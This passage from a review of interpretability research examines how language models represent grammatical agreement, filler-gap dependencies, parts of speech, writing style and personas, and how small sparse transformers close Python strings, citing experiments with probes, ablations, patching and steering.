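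To check that the selection was reliable, the researchers split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and selected units from each half separately. The two sets shared 63 to 95 per cent of their units, depending on the phenomenon, whereas two random sets would share about 1 per cent. The overlap was also about 1 per cent when they used only grammatical sentences and arbitrarily labelled half of them ungrammatical, so the method isn't just picking out erratic units.

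Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on the unused half of the pairs by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop was 0.76 points for DeepSeek 7B, 12.72 for Mistral 7B, 20.91 for Gemma, and between 3.9 and 5.6 for the other four models.

The advantage over random units also depends on the method. Removing the top 5 per cent of units lost 15.17 points, but removing a random 5 per cent lost 12.72, so most of the damage came from removing that many units of any kind. When activations were replaced with an average instead of zero, the loss was 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random ones. This second result is less worrying than it looks, because the researchers used one average for all units instead of each unit's own. That average is close to zero in most of the models but often not in GPT-2, which is probably the main source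 of the extra damage from random units.

### Agreement shares units, but grammar as a whole does not

The researchers then compared the selected units across phenomena. The largest overlaps were among types of agreement: determiner with noun ("these keys"), subject with verb, and anaphor with antecedent (a word like "herself" with the person it refers to). The table gives the average percentage of selected units that two phenomena share.

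| Type of agreement | Within the same type | With other types of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject–verb | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Anaphor | 23% | 15% | 6% |

There is good evidence that no single module checks all of a model's grammar. The units in such a module should react to every kind of error, which would put them in the top 1 per cent for most phenomena. No unit in any model is in the top 1 per cent for all 67 phenomena, and the most widely shared one, in Gemma, is there for 52. Phenomena involving quantifiers each have a stable set of units, but they share only 2 per cent of them with each other, less than they share with unrelated phenomena. These results are not good evidence against rules, since a model could have many rules with separate components for each.

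The overlaps within agreement also call for some caution. The determiner–noun agreement phenomena overlap so much partly because they are nearly the same. The two with the largest overlap, 86 per cent, differ only in whether the ungrammatical sentence changes the noun or the determiner. The researchers also replaced nouns and verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped by 13 per cent with the agreement units. That is more than agreement shares with the rest of grammar, and only slightly less than anaphor agreement shares with the other types of agreement. Some of the overlap between types of agreement may therefore come from units that respond to any odd word.

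All these measurements come from the end of the sentence, after the error. They show that the model registers a wrong verb, but not how it would have chosen the right one. The study also doesn't test whether removing only the shared units damages every type of agreement.

### The same comparison across languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the analysis in Russian and Chinese with Gemma. Russian agreement phenomena shared 10 per cent of their units with English agreement, about twice as much as with other English grammar. For Chinese, the average overlap with English was 2 per cent, and for two of the three types of agreement it was no higher than chance. The Chinese types shared only 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of their units with one another. The paper's claim that different types of agreement share units in all three languages therefore has much weaker support in Chinese.

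For subject–verb agreement in 57 languages, overlap rose with grammatical similarity (rank correlation 0.46). Languages with similar grammar are often related and have similar words too, so the correlation could reflect a shared rule or shared vocabulary.

Gidi and colleagues provide a better test because they intervened on the model. Their prompts had the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she", translated into each language. They patched one attention head at a time from a prompt with a different pronoun and measured how far the prediction moved toward the verb form for that pronoun. Within each model, they then correlated the maps of important heads between languages.

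The maps were similar for languages that mark agreement on the verb and less similar for languages that don't. The similarity was greatest when the score measured the preference for one verb form over its rival, rather than the score of the correct form alone. English marks agreement only in forms like "speaks", and only in those cases did its map become more like those of the other agreeing languages. This suggests that the sharing depends on the grammatical operation and not just on the language.

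Heads that were important in two languages also divided their attention similarly in both, with a similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure compares only the shares of attention that go to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and "everything else" gets more than two thirds. The experiment supports a shared mechanism for person and number, but it does not test how a model finds the subject of an ordinary sentence, because the prompts put the pronoun immediately before the verb.

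### Nouns that models learned from pictures

With familiar words, it is hard to rule out that a model has memorized pairs like "keys are". Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, avoided this problem by teaching new nouns to two Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text. They added two tokens to the vocabulary, called "wug" and "wugs" for convenience. The models had no access to the spelling, so they could not use the -s to identify the plural. The captions differed only in the new word, as in "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs", and only the pictures showed whether there was one creature or several. Training changed only the embeddings of the two new words.

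The models then chose between verb forms in 2,800 test sentences with up to three distracting nouns. They were less accurate than with real nouns, and their accuracy fell as the number of distracting nouns increased, but it stayed above chance even with three. The new embeddings had moved towards those of real nouns with the same grammatical number.

Before adding the new nouns, the researchers had used four methods to find components or directions that switch the verb after real nouns. Intervening on the same components or directions also switched the verb after the new nouns. It made no statistically detectable difference whether the models had learned the nouns from pictures or from sentences that revealed their number.

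Stored noun–verb pairs cannot explain this result. These models use the same vectors for input and output words, so training a model to predict "wugs" from a picture of several creatures probably pushes the embedding of "wugs" towards those of the plural nouns the model would otherwise predict. In other words, the models already have a category for number, and training can add new words to it. The errors with distracting nouns suggest that finding the noun the verb should agree with is a separate problem.

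### One direction for questions, clefts and relative clauses

Agreement is only one kind of grammatical dependency. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. The sentence can end after "liked", whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs an object such as "him".

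In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) asked whether Pythia models handle seven filler-gap constructions in the same way. These included embedded questions, relative clauses and clefts like "It was the boy that the man liked". They used distributed alignment search to learn a direction in the activations that controls whether the model expects a gap in one construction. They then swapped the value along that direction in another construction and measured the change in the odds of the expected next token, such as a full stop rather than "him".

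The swaps worked on constructions that the researchers had left out when they learned the direction. In single-clause sentences, they worked significantly better at every position than in two control tasks. One was subject–verb agreement over a similar distance, and the other was a choice between transitive and intransitive verbs, where the model also has to predict either a full stop or an object. The direction does more than make a full stop likelier, because otherwise the swaps would have worked on the verbs too.

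A rule predicts this kind of reuse, but the reuse depended on features that the usual grammatical account treats as irrelevant. Transfer was weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing (usually from "who" to "what"), even within one construction. Directions from common constructions tended to work in other constructions, and rare constructions tended to respond to directions from others. Restrictive relative clauses are the most common of the seven constructions, but their directions transferred poorly. Directions from one-clause sentences also lost much of their effect at the first verb of a two-clause sentence, then partly regained it towards the second verb.

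Boguraev and colleagues point out that linguists haven't agreed how systematic behaviour must be to count as following a rule, and that the relevant categories may be fuzzy in people too. The simplest reading is that the models have a mechanism for gaps that works across constructions, but works best on sentences similar to the examples it was learned from.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that pairs of filler-gap phenomena share only about 13 per cent of their selected units. The two results are compatible, because a direction can combine small contributions from thousands of units, few of which need to be among the top 1 per cent. Selecting only the top units could therefore miss a shared rule encoded this way.

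### Parts of speech in sparse features

Rules about subjects and verbs need categories like noun and verb, so a model that follows such rules might have a feature for each category. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues looked for these features in a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained on Llama-3-8B. They ran a corpus with part-of-speech labels through the model and recorded which features were active near its last layer. For each of 17 parts of speech, they ranked the features by their weight in a probe and kept as many of the top ones as it took for 95 per cent of the words in that category to activate at least one.

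Together these groups contained 498 features, of which 12 per cent belonged to more than one category. A classifier using only these features labelled words correctly about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for randomly chosen features. But no single feature stood for "noun" or "verb", and the groups were not exclusive. Features for adjectives, for example, were often active on nouns. On a scale where 1 means that only the matching group is active on a word and 0.06 is chance, the average was 0.27. Categories with few words, such as determiners, needed fewer features. Bondielli and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of word forms, not to greater abstraction.

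They also trained a probe on random labels, one for each word, to see how well it could do by memorising words. It reached 54 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the probe trained on real labels. However, a probe trained on the input embeddings, before any layer has added context, also reached 88 per cent, so most of this information is available from the word alone. The study shows that models represent parts of speech in overlapping groups of features, but the researchers did not intervene on those features.

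### When a sentence template predicts the subject area

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, present the most direct evidence for a surface cue. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that often recurs in training text. They trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples based on Wikipedia facts, and gave each type of fact its own template. A fact about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

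They then tested the models with the original wording and with four variations. Three kept the template but used synonyms, antonyms or random words with the same parts of speech. The fourth was a paraphrase with a different structure. Each test used either the template from the fact's own subject area or one from another area, such as the template for an artist's genre. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned 13B model answered correctly.

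| Wording | Template from the same area | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the original wording, the 1B model's accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 and the 7B model's from 0.92 to 0.51. Larger models were no less dependent on the template. With antonyms, the model gave the same answer even when the wording meant something else. However, accuracy collapsed with random words, although the sequence of parts of speech was unchanged. The paper's example of a model answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" was not typical. The models evidently needed some of the familiar wording as well as the template.

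The design also encouraged models to rely on the template. The researchers deliberately used vague phrases like "an association with" so that the words would not reveal the subject area, which left the template as the main clue to which fact about Paris the model should give. The experiment shows that models can learn such a cue when the training data make it useful, but not that they usually do.

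To test whether ordinary training has the same effect, the researchers used prompts from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. When they changed the template, accuracy with synonyms in classifying texts as positive or negative fell from 0.85 to 0.48 in OLMo-2-7B and from 0.69 to 0.36 in GPT-4o. On a test of logical inference between sentences, it fell from 0.61 to 0.46 in OLMo-2-7B and from 0.44 to 0.21 in GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy hardly changed on either task.

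Shaib and colleagues could confirm only that OLMo-2 had trained on these tasks. They also defined the two conditions by earlier results. For each question, they counted the templates that had already produced a correct answer as the same area and those that had produced a wrong one as another area. This is a problem because a prompt that worked will often still work with synonyms, so any model that is sensitive to phrasing would show a gap between the two conditions, whatever the reason.

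### Errors from a nearby noun

Subject–verb agreement can test whether a model follows structure or nearby words. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tested eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters on sentences like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed". The incorrect "were" was about five times as probable as after "the slogan on the poster" (its surprisal was 2.4 bits lower). The models still gave correct verbs higher probability overall, with an average surprisal of 5.5 bits compared with 11.3 for incorrect ones. People similarly read the incorrect verb faster when the nearby noun is plural.

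A cue such as "agree with the nearest noun" would explain this result but not the next one. In "The marines who the officer want to promote", the nearest noun, "officer", is the subject of "want", and the distracting noun comes earlier. Most of the models still assigned "want" a higher probability when the first noun was "marines" than when it was "marine". An n-gram model whose window was too short to include "marines" could not make this error.

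The models otherwise disagreed on these sentences, and none matched the pattern in people. Ten of the eleven even gave a correct plural verb a higher probability when the distracting noun was singular, the opposite of what theories of human reading predict. Von der Malsburg and Padó also raise the possibility that models copy agreement errors from their training text. If so, such an error would not show that the model lacks the rule.

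Evidence of a surface cue is clearer early in training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small Pythia models with ten random seeds for each size. Like Yao and colleagues, they found an early preference for "is". It seems to reflect frequency, because the models also preferred the more common "admire" to "admires". Between about steps 128 and 512, the noun just before the verb began to affect the choice between "is" and "are". The models improved on "The athletes near the bikes", where both nouns are plural, and got worse on "The athlete near the bikes". Later, accuracy rose in all conditions.

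The effect of the preceding noun appeared later for verbs like "admires", which the tokenizer splits in two. This would be expected if the models learned two-token patterns before three-token ones. Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether the models were literally using n-grams or had a more general ability to use longer contexts. In either case, the average score doesn't show the stage when models get worse on one kind of sentence because they have learned a cue that helps with others.

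*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) proposed that transformers match a verb with the nouns around it by a flat pattern, without building a tree of the sentence. It predicted that this mechanism would cause attraction errors, linking the verb to the wrong noun, unless a special rule skipped nouns in prepositional phrases. When tested, transformers trained to parse sentences made the predicted errors. Similarly, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes of models' internal representations became less accurate at linking subjects to verbs with each added prepositional phrase.

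### How a shared mechanism could still make these errors

The evidence for shared components mostly concerns number, while most of the errors are in finding the subject, a step the 18-neuron agreement circuit doesn't explain. A model could therefore use one number signal for all nouns but rely on imperfect cues to decide which noun supplies it. Such a model would write "are" after "The key to the cabinets" if the shared mechanism received the number of "cabinets" instead of "key". The picture experiment fits this account, since the new nouns used an existing number mechanism and distracting nouns could still disrupt agreement with them.

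The template results are also compatible with shared grammar mechanisms. They concern which answer a model associates with a sentence pattern, and a model could make that association and still choose correct verb forms.

Alternatively, agreement errors may occur because the shared mechanism has the right number but a separate, short-range route from the nearest noun to the verb overrides it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could start with "The guard near the doctors" and "Near the guard the doctors". Both use the same five words, keep the nouns in the same order and end in "the doctors", but the first needs "is" and the second needs "are". A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would choose "are" for both, and one that uses the first noun would choose "is".

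Patching components between these sentences would show which ones determine the noun the verb agrees with. The researchers would then test those components on other constructions, including the relative clause in "The guard the doctors like", and on invented nouns in every combination of singular and plural. If the components select the subject by a general rule, patching them should still switch which noun the verb agrees with. If they only skip nouns after prepositions, they should fail on the relative clause, which has no preposition.

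The researchers could also examine sentences in which the model chooses the wrong verb form, and measure the singular or plural signal that reaches the verb position. If the signal matches the distracting noun, the model selected the wrong noun. If it matches the subject, something else must have pushed the verb towards the wrong form, and patching the nearest noun's other connections to the verb position could show whether a short-range cue was responsible.

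## Whether style is a set of word preferences or a lasting state

Grammar usually allows only one form of a verb, but style is a choice between correct forms. "Gonna" and "going to" both fit after "I'm", and a single "gonna" doesn't make a text casual. To write a casual paragraph, a model has to make many such choices consistently. It might do so with a mechanism as local as a bigram table, or it might represent the style itself.

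### What researchers count, and why content gets in the way

*A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, by Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues, defines linguistic style as distinctive patterns in the language of a person, group or situation. These patterns may correlate with meaning but should not mainly reflect it. Researchers measure sentence length, punctuation, spellings such as "goin'", and the use of function words, which are grammatical words like "of" and "but". Function words and short runs of letters have worked especially well for telling authors apart. Register shows up in several of these measures at once, so researchers often rate it on a scale from casual to formal instead.

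An example from the survey shows how hard it is to change only the style. In an 18-word joke posted online, a student on a video call with an academic adviser "feels like the victim of a home invasion". When asked to rewrite the post in the style of Wikipedia, GPT-5.2 used 25 words and wrote that the student "experiences the interaction as an intrusion into his private living space". The new version is more formal, but it loses the comparison to a home invasion, which made the post funny. Content also affects style. Wegmann and colleagues point out that the same person may talk more casually about American football than about ballroom dancing, so a classifier that seems to detect casual language could be detecting the topic instead.

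*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each kind of word contributes to an author's style. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on about 643,000 tokens by one of eight novelists, and tested them on books left out of the training. The model trained on a book's own author always predicted that book best. The researchers then repeated the training on altered texts. When they replaced every function word with the same marker, leaving only content words, the models still reliably recognised six of the eight authors. The models recognised five authors from function words alone and three from parts of speech alone.

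The difference between content words and function words was not statistically significant, so an author's style seems to be spread over both kinds of word, with less of it carried by sentence patterns alone. The experiment can't show whether the content words helped because Melville favored certain adjectives or because he wrote about whales.

### Two explanations for a consistent style

A style could be a large set of small preferences that recent words trigger. "Dude" makes "gonna" more likely, "gonna" makes "kinda" more likely, and the paragraph stays casual without the model representing casualness. Alternatively, the model could have a lasting representation of the style that shifts many word choices together, including choices between words that have never occurred near the original cue.

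In a transformer, only attention heads move information between positions. A style state can therefore last only if heads keep copying it to new positions, either from the words that set the style or from later positions that have already received it.

A small calculation shows how the two accounts could differ. Suppose a model writes a casual sentence 60 per cent of the time after a casual one and 10 per cent of the time after a formal one, and uses nothing but the previous sentence. The chance that the nth sentence after a casual one is also casual is

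p(n) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ

This gives a 60 per cent chance that the next sentence is casual, 40 for the one after and 30 for the third. By the tenth, the chance is almost back to its long-run level of 20 per cent. If a lasting representation held the chance at 60 per cent, the tenth sentence would be as likely to be casual as the first.

The two explanations are harder to tell apart in real models, which can attend to much more than one sentence. If a model responds to the proportion of casual sentences in the text so far, a casual opening can sustain itself, because each new casual sentence makes the next more likely. Staying casual for ten pages therefore doesn't show that a model has any memory of the style beyond the text itself.

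It therefore matters whether an experiment shows detection, control or persistence. Detection means that a researcher can read the style from the model's activations. Control means that changing some component changes the style of the output. Persistence means that the style outlasts its cause. To test persistence, a researcher would induce a style briefly, remove the cause, and measure how long the model's word choices continue to reflect the style. Steering experiments seldom do this, because they usually add the steering direction again at every token.

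### Recognising an author from a few lines

In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) ran short excerpts from novels, mostly between 10 and 100 tokens long, through Llama 3.2 1B and trained probes on the residual stream at the last token of each excerpt. With long enough excerpts and deep enough layers, a linear probe could distinguish George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* more than 90 per cent of the time. It did worse in early layers, where attention has had few layers in which to move information about the earlier words to the last position.

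A more flexible probe, given 128-token excerpts from 13 books, identified the right book 75 per cent of the time. Many of its errors were between books by the same author. The rate of confusion was 37.5 per cent among Jane Austen's novels and 1.5 per cent between hers and other authors' books. For Melville the rates were much closer, at 6.6 and 2.1 per cent. *Moby Dick* and *Pierre* share far less subject matter than Austen's novels do, so the probe may have relied partly on subject.

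Two further tests support the same conclusion. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within every excerpt, a probe still separated Eliot from Woolf with 97 per cent accuracy. Word order was evidently unnecessary, which suggests that the probe used vocabulary. They also trained a probe to tell Flaubert from Hugo in French, and it was about 80 per cent accurate on both the French texts and their English translations. Translation replaces every function word but keeps the characters, places and events.

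To control for topic, Sarfati and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write fiction on the same six themes, such as guilt and sailing. Probes could still distinguish the two models' writing. This is good evidence that theme doesn't fully explain the result, although two models can give the same theme different characters and settings. The researchers did not change any activations to test whether the model uses this information when it writes, so the study shows only that the information can be detected.

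In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in which the availability of stylistic information doesn't predict how well a model uses it. They studied encoders, networks that turn a passage into vectors and don't generate text. The encoders had to decide whether two scholarly passages had the same authors. Non-matching passages came from the same academic field, so topic helped little.

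The encoders had the same starting weights and training data but different ways of comparing passages. One averages all the token vectors in each passage and compares the two averages. Another looks for the best match for each token:

score = sum over tokens i in passage A of (highest cosine similarity between i and any token in passage B)

In a search test, 12 per cent of the correct passages appeared in the top 20 results with averaging, and 49 per cent with token matching. Yet probes for word length, punctuation and function words worked equally well at each layer of both encoders, and just as well in an encoder that had never been trained to recognise authors.

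Kulumba and colleagues then used activation patching to find where the encoders rely on information about authorship. They ran a passage by a different author through the encoder and replaced one layer's activations with those from a passage by the right author. The correct ranking began to recover at about layer 9 when the scoring method was averaging and at about layer 15 when it was token matching. They conclude that the scoring method determines where the encoder assembles the authorship signal.

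The patching result is harder to interpret than the probe results. If the patch replaced the activations at every position, the later layers would receive nothing from the original passage, and the score should recover fully from any layer. The partial recovery must therefore depend on something the patch leaves unchanged, which the description of the method does not identify. The patch also transfers everything the layer represents, so it doesn't show that the encoder uses the particular cues the probes can read. On the question of style in generated text, the study is evidence of detection, and a cue can be readable at every layer but still contribute little to the result.

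### Features for informal register

Kialy and colleagues studied slang and literal uses of words such as "fire" and "sick", and moved from detecting slang to controlling it. They searched for slang features separately in English, Hebrew and Russian, then looked for features that scored in the top 100 in all three languages.

Gemma-2-9B-IT has nine shared slang features at layer 9 and ten at layer 20. The researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times to see how many would appear by chance, and found an average below one and a maximum of seven. But most of the model's slang features are specific to one or two languages, and about 210 at each layer are on only one language's list.

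One of the shared features at layer 20 is active on 60 per cent of English slang tokens and 8 per cent of literal ones. In Hebrew the figures are 24 and 3 per cent, and in Russian 29 and 1 per cent. The feature raises the scores of words like "dudes", "guys" and "funky". About half of the shared features promote recognisably informal words, and the rest promote words with no obvious pattern.

For the steering test, Kialy and colleagues averaged the output vectors of the ten features at layer 20 and added the result to the residual stream at every generated token. The model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was", in nine languages. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1.

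Stronger steering towards slang made the text less formal in every language. The correlation between steering strength and formality ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 in the three languages used to find the features, and from −0.33 to −0.51 in six others (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic). In those six, average formality fell from 0.55 at the formal extreme to 0.25 at the informal one. In English, over a slightly wider range of strengths, the slang features moved formality from 0.62 to 0.17, while five sets of random features left it at about 0.43.

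When steered towards informality, the model called the movie "so good" in English but used the word for "bomb" in Russian, so it wasn't simply translating English slang. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because "bomb" is also the most frequent of the Russian slang terms the researchers used to find the features. The six other languages avoid this problem because the researchers used none of their words in that search.

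A direction found in English, Hebrew and Russian can also make text in other languages, such as Thai, less formal. This transfer is the best evidence so far that a model can shift many stylistic choices through one representation. If the model had only learned a separate preference for each pair of words, there would be no reason to expect it.

It is unclear how general the representation is. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77 in English but only 0.37 in Russian. Among the six new languages, the researchers checked the ratings only for German. About a tenth of the steered completions switched language, mostly to English. The slang senses of "fire" and "sick" express enthusiasm, so the direction may combine casualness with emotion. Kialy and colleagues accept that the two senses of such words can differ in meaning and feeling as well as register, and they describe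 the features as strongly associated with informality, not as independent of content.

The researchers added the direction the whole time the model was writing, and the outputs were short completions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a casual style would persist for the rest of a page after a few steered words.

### Three attention heads for six personas

Features show what a model represents, but a style that lasts also needs attention heads to carry it between positions. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for such heads in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used system prompts, instructions that come before a conversation, to make the models adopt six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and helpless. For each persona, they averaged a head's output over the response tokens and subtracted its average output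 under a neutral prompt. They then calculated how much this difference contributed to the change in the whole layer's attention output:

contribution of a head = (change in the head's output) · (change in the layer's attention output)

Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen and three in layer 14 of Llama had the highest scores for all six personas. With a neutral system prompt, steering any one of these heads made the persona stronger, though the most effective head varied by persona.

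Steering only these heads also damaged the text less than steering the residual stream, which carries a lot of unrelated information. For the humorous persona in Qwen, while keeping coherence at 80 out of 100 or higher, the researchers could reach an average humour score of 61 by steering the three heads and 18 by steering the residual stream after the MLP.

The evidence that these heads are necessary is less specific. In Qwen, the researchers kept the system prompt that asked for a persona and set high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then also in layers 15 and 19. The persona scores fell sharply, whereas removing random heads had no such effect. So heads in at least three layers seem to matter, though steering three heads in one layer is enough to produce a persona. Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also have such heads in several layers.

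Since the same heads serve humour, passion and helplessness, they probably carry information about style rather than represent any one style, much as the agreement head in pythia-1b carries singular or plural depending on the subject. The persona heads may plausibly fetch information from the system prompt each time the model writes a token. If so, a persona would last as long as the heads could retrieve that information, and the model would not need to maintain a separate state.

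The tests do not settle whether style is a lasting state. The researchers steered every token of the response, and in the ablations they removed the heads throughout the prompt and the response. The results therefore show that these interventions control the output, but not that the effects would persist if the interventions stopped. It is also debatable how much of this control is over style, since an evil or hallucinating persona changes what the model says as well as how it says it.

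### Literary techniques, and one that has no single feature

A literary technique often involves more than choosing casual or formal words. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and Oliveira (2026) looked for features behind three techniques in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The best known is "show, don't tell", the advice to convey emotion through physical detail instead of naming it. They had the models write 60 scenes with and without this instruction, then looked for the feature whose activity rose most with the instruction.

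They found one such feature in each model. When they steered Gemma with it, the model wrote a scene of two people breaking up over dinner that opened with the clink of silverware and the hiss of a steamer, and it didn't name anyone's feelings. Llama's scene also gained concrete detail, including street lamps and a corner table. But it still had a "melancholy veil" over the room and hearts that "weighed heavy", so the feature seems to have made the prose more atmospheric without stopping the model from stating emotions outright.

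The researchers also steered with the Llama feature, at the same strength, while asking the model about its inner experience, and the model described its body as a story being read. Steering too strongly with the feature turned fiction into something like academic prose. The feature may represent a broader literary manner that includes "show, don't tell", not just that technique.

Presa and Oliveira wrote 12 minimal pairs for each of the other two techniques, with the same content in two styles. One technique was defamiliarization, which describes a familiar thing as if the narrator had never seen it before. They found a feature for it in Llama, and text steered with that feature had the intended style in 7 of 10 cases.

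The other was free indirect discourse, in which a third-person narrator gives a character's thoughts without a phrase like "she thought". In "She looked at the clock. Late again! Would he never learn?", the last two sentences are the character's thoughts. No single feature produced free indirect discourse, and the candidate features tended to produce defamiliarization instead.

Presa and Oliveira suggest that free indirect discourse is structural rather than lexical, because it depends on leaving out phrases like "she thought" and on how the sentences break up. That is plausible, since "Late again!" is free indirect discourse only because of the narration around it and would be ordinary speech in quotation marks. A feature that promotes certain words could make a text more casual or sensory, but it could not easily track whose thoughts a sentence expresses.

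The failure is still weak evidence that the models have no representation of the technique. The search covered only one layer of each model and used only 12 pairs. It could have missed a direction that combines many features. The positive results don't show whether a style persists either, because they cover passages of at most 140 tokens and the steering was on throughout.

### What remains when the cue stops

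Some experiments follow a style over a longer stretch. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) compares three ways of keeping Llama-3-8B in a style, such as pessimistic, over conversations of up to 40 turns. One way, repeating the instruction, maintained the style, but the repeated text helped fill the model's 8,192-token context by turn 23. Another, changing the model's weights, maintained the style without using any context. Because the edit stays in the weights and acts on every token, the experiment demonstrates lasting control but doesn't show that a style continues after its cause is removed.

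In ordinary use, a shift in a model's style usually comes from earlier text. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a model continuing another model's conversation takes on that model's style, and that the effect is still present six turns later. The effect shrinks if someone first paraphrases the earlier turns. The paraphrases keep most of the content but remove much of the style, so the model must be responding at least partly to style. But the original turns remain in the context, where the model can consult them at every token, so the effect could persist without a lasting state.

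Models don't always pick up a style so readily. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026), Gemma continued Reddit posts from their first 20, 40, 60 or 80 words. The extra words made little difference to how closely the continuation matched the human writer's style. If each stylistic word independently made that style more likely, four times as much text should have brought the match noticeably closer. This result comes from only one model, though, and 80 words of a stranger's post may be a weaker cue than several conversation turns that the model treats as its own.

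If the opening of a text set a lasting state, one might also expect the first sentences to influence later predictions unusually strongly. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measures this influence by removing earlier sentences one at a time and recording the change in a later prediction. The influence was spread over many sentences and faded gradually with distance. Among sentences at the same distance from the prediction, position in the text made no difference in transcripts of talks. In fiction, the first one or two sentences had slightly more influence, probably because they introduce people and things that come up again. These measurements cover prediction in general, and style could behave differently.

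The closest thing to a test that removes the cue comes from Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Xiang distinguishes two places where a model can hold information about its prompt: the text it has written since, which anyone can read, and its own activations. To isolate the activations, Xiang gave models two different prompts and followed both with exactly the same human-written passage. The prompts differed in a single word, in phrasing, in genre or in language. Because the passage was the same in both cases, any remaining difference between the activations had to come from the prompt:

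offset after t tokens = (activation after prompt A and the passage) − (activation after prompt B and the passage)

The offset shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the token position. In trained models, α is about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers, so the offset at token 1,024 is only 5 to 10 per cent of its size at token 16. In untrained models of the same design, α is between about 0.2 and 0.5, so 13 to 44 per cent would remain over the same distance. Training therefore makes the offset from the prompt fade faster.

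Xiang traces this to two routes. Attention heads can read the prompt directly, but the prompt's share of the context shrinks as the text grows. Heads can also read later tokens that have absorbed information about the prompt, which Xiang calls relay. A style passed from position to position, independently of the words, would need relay, but in the Pythia models, training suppresses relay within about the first billion tokens. When Xiang increased attention to the prompt, the decay stopped or reversed, so a prompt's influence seems to last mainly when heads can keep reading it.

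Together with the register features, this suggests that style is something between a set of word preferences and a lasting state. A model can have a general representation of casualness that affects many words at once, but still have to rebuild it at each position from the casual text in its context. Xiang similarly expects that when a model writes freely, the properties of the prompt that persist, such as its language, are carried by the text the model has already produced.

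The evidence for the second half of that account is less direct. Xiang measured activations rather than word choices, and a small difference in activations could still change whether the model writes "gonna" or "going to". The shared passages also came from Wikipedia, and a model that predicts well would stop expecting slang after several hundred words of encyclopaedic prose. A style might last longer if the text in between suited either register.

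A harder test would be whether a style survives when the surrounding text is in the opposite style. *Memory Inception* (2026) describes such a test for chat models, using 204 dialogues. It fills the context with earlier replies in the opposite style, sets the target style once by changing the stored keys and values that attention heads read, and scores every later turn without repeating the instruction. Since those stored vectors presumably stay available, this measures whether a cue can withstand competing text. Removing the vectors after the first turn and filling the gap with text that fits both styles would test persistence instead.

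## How far local mechanisms keep a longer text consistent

Errors in Python syntax are easier to pinpoint than the moment a text stops being casual, because syntax is either right or wrong. A string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and a list whose last item is another list has to end with two closing brackets. The matching tokens can be far apart, so code shows how much consistency simple mechanisms can provide and how they fail.

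### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. To make the models' circuits easier to understand, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many components.

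The researchers gave these models 20 simple tasks that each required choosing between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held everything else at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance.

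In one task, the model has to close a string that begins with `("` or `('`, each of which is a single token. The circuit uses two neurons and one attention head. In the first layer, one neuron responds to both opening tokens, marking where the string begins. The other gives a positive signal for a double quotation mark and a negative one for a single quotation mark. In layer 10, the attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is constant, so it attends to the start of the string, copies the type of quotation mark from there, and raises the score of the matching mark.

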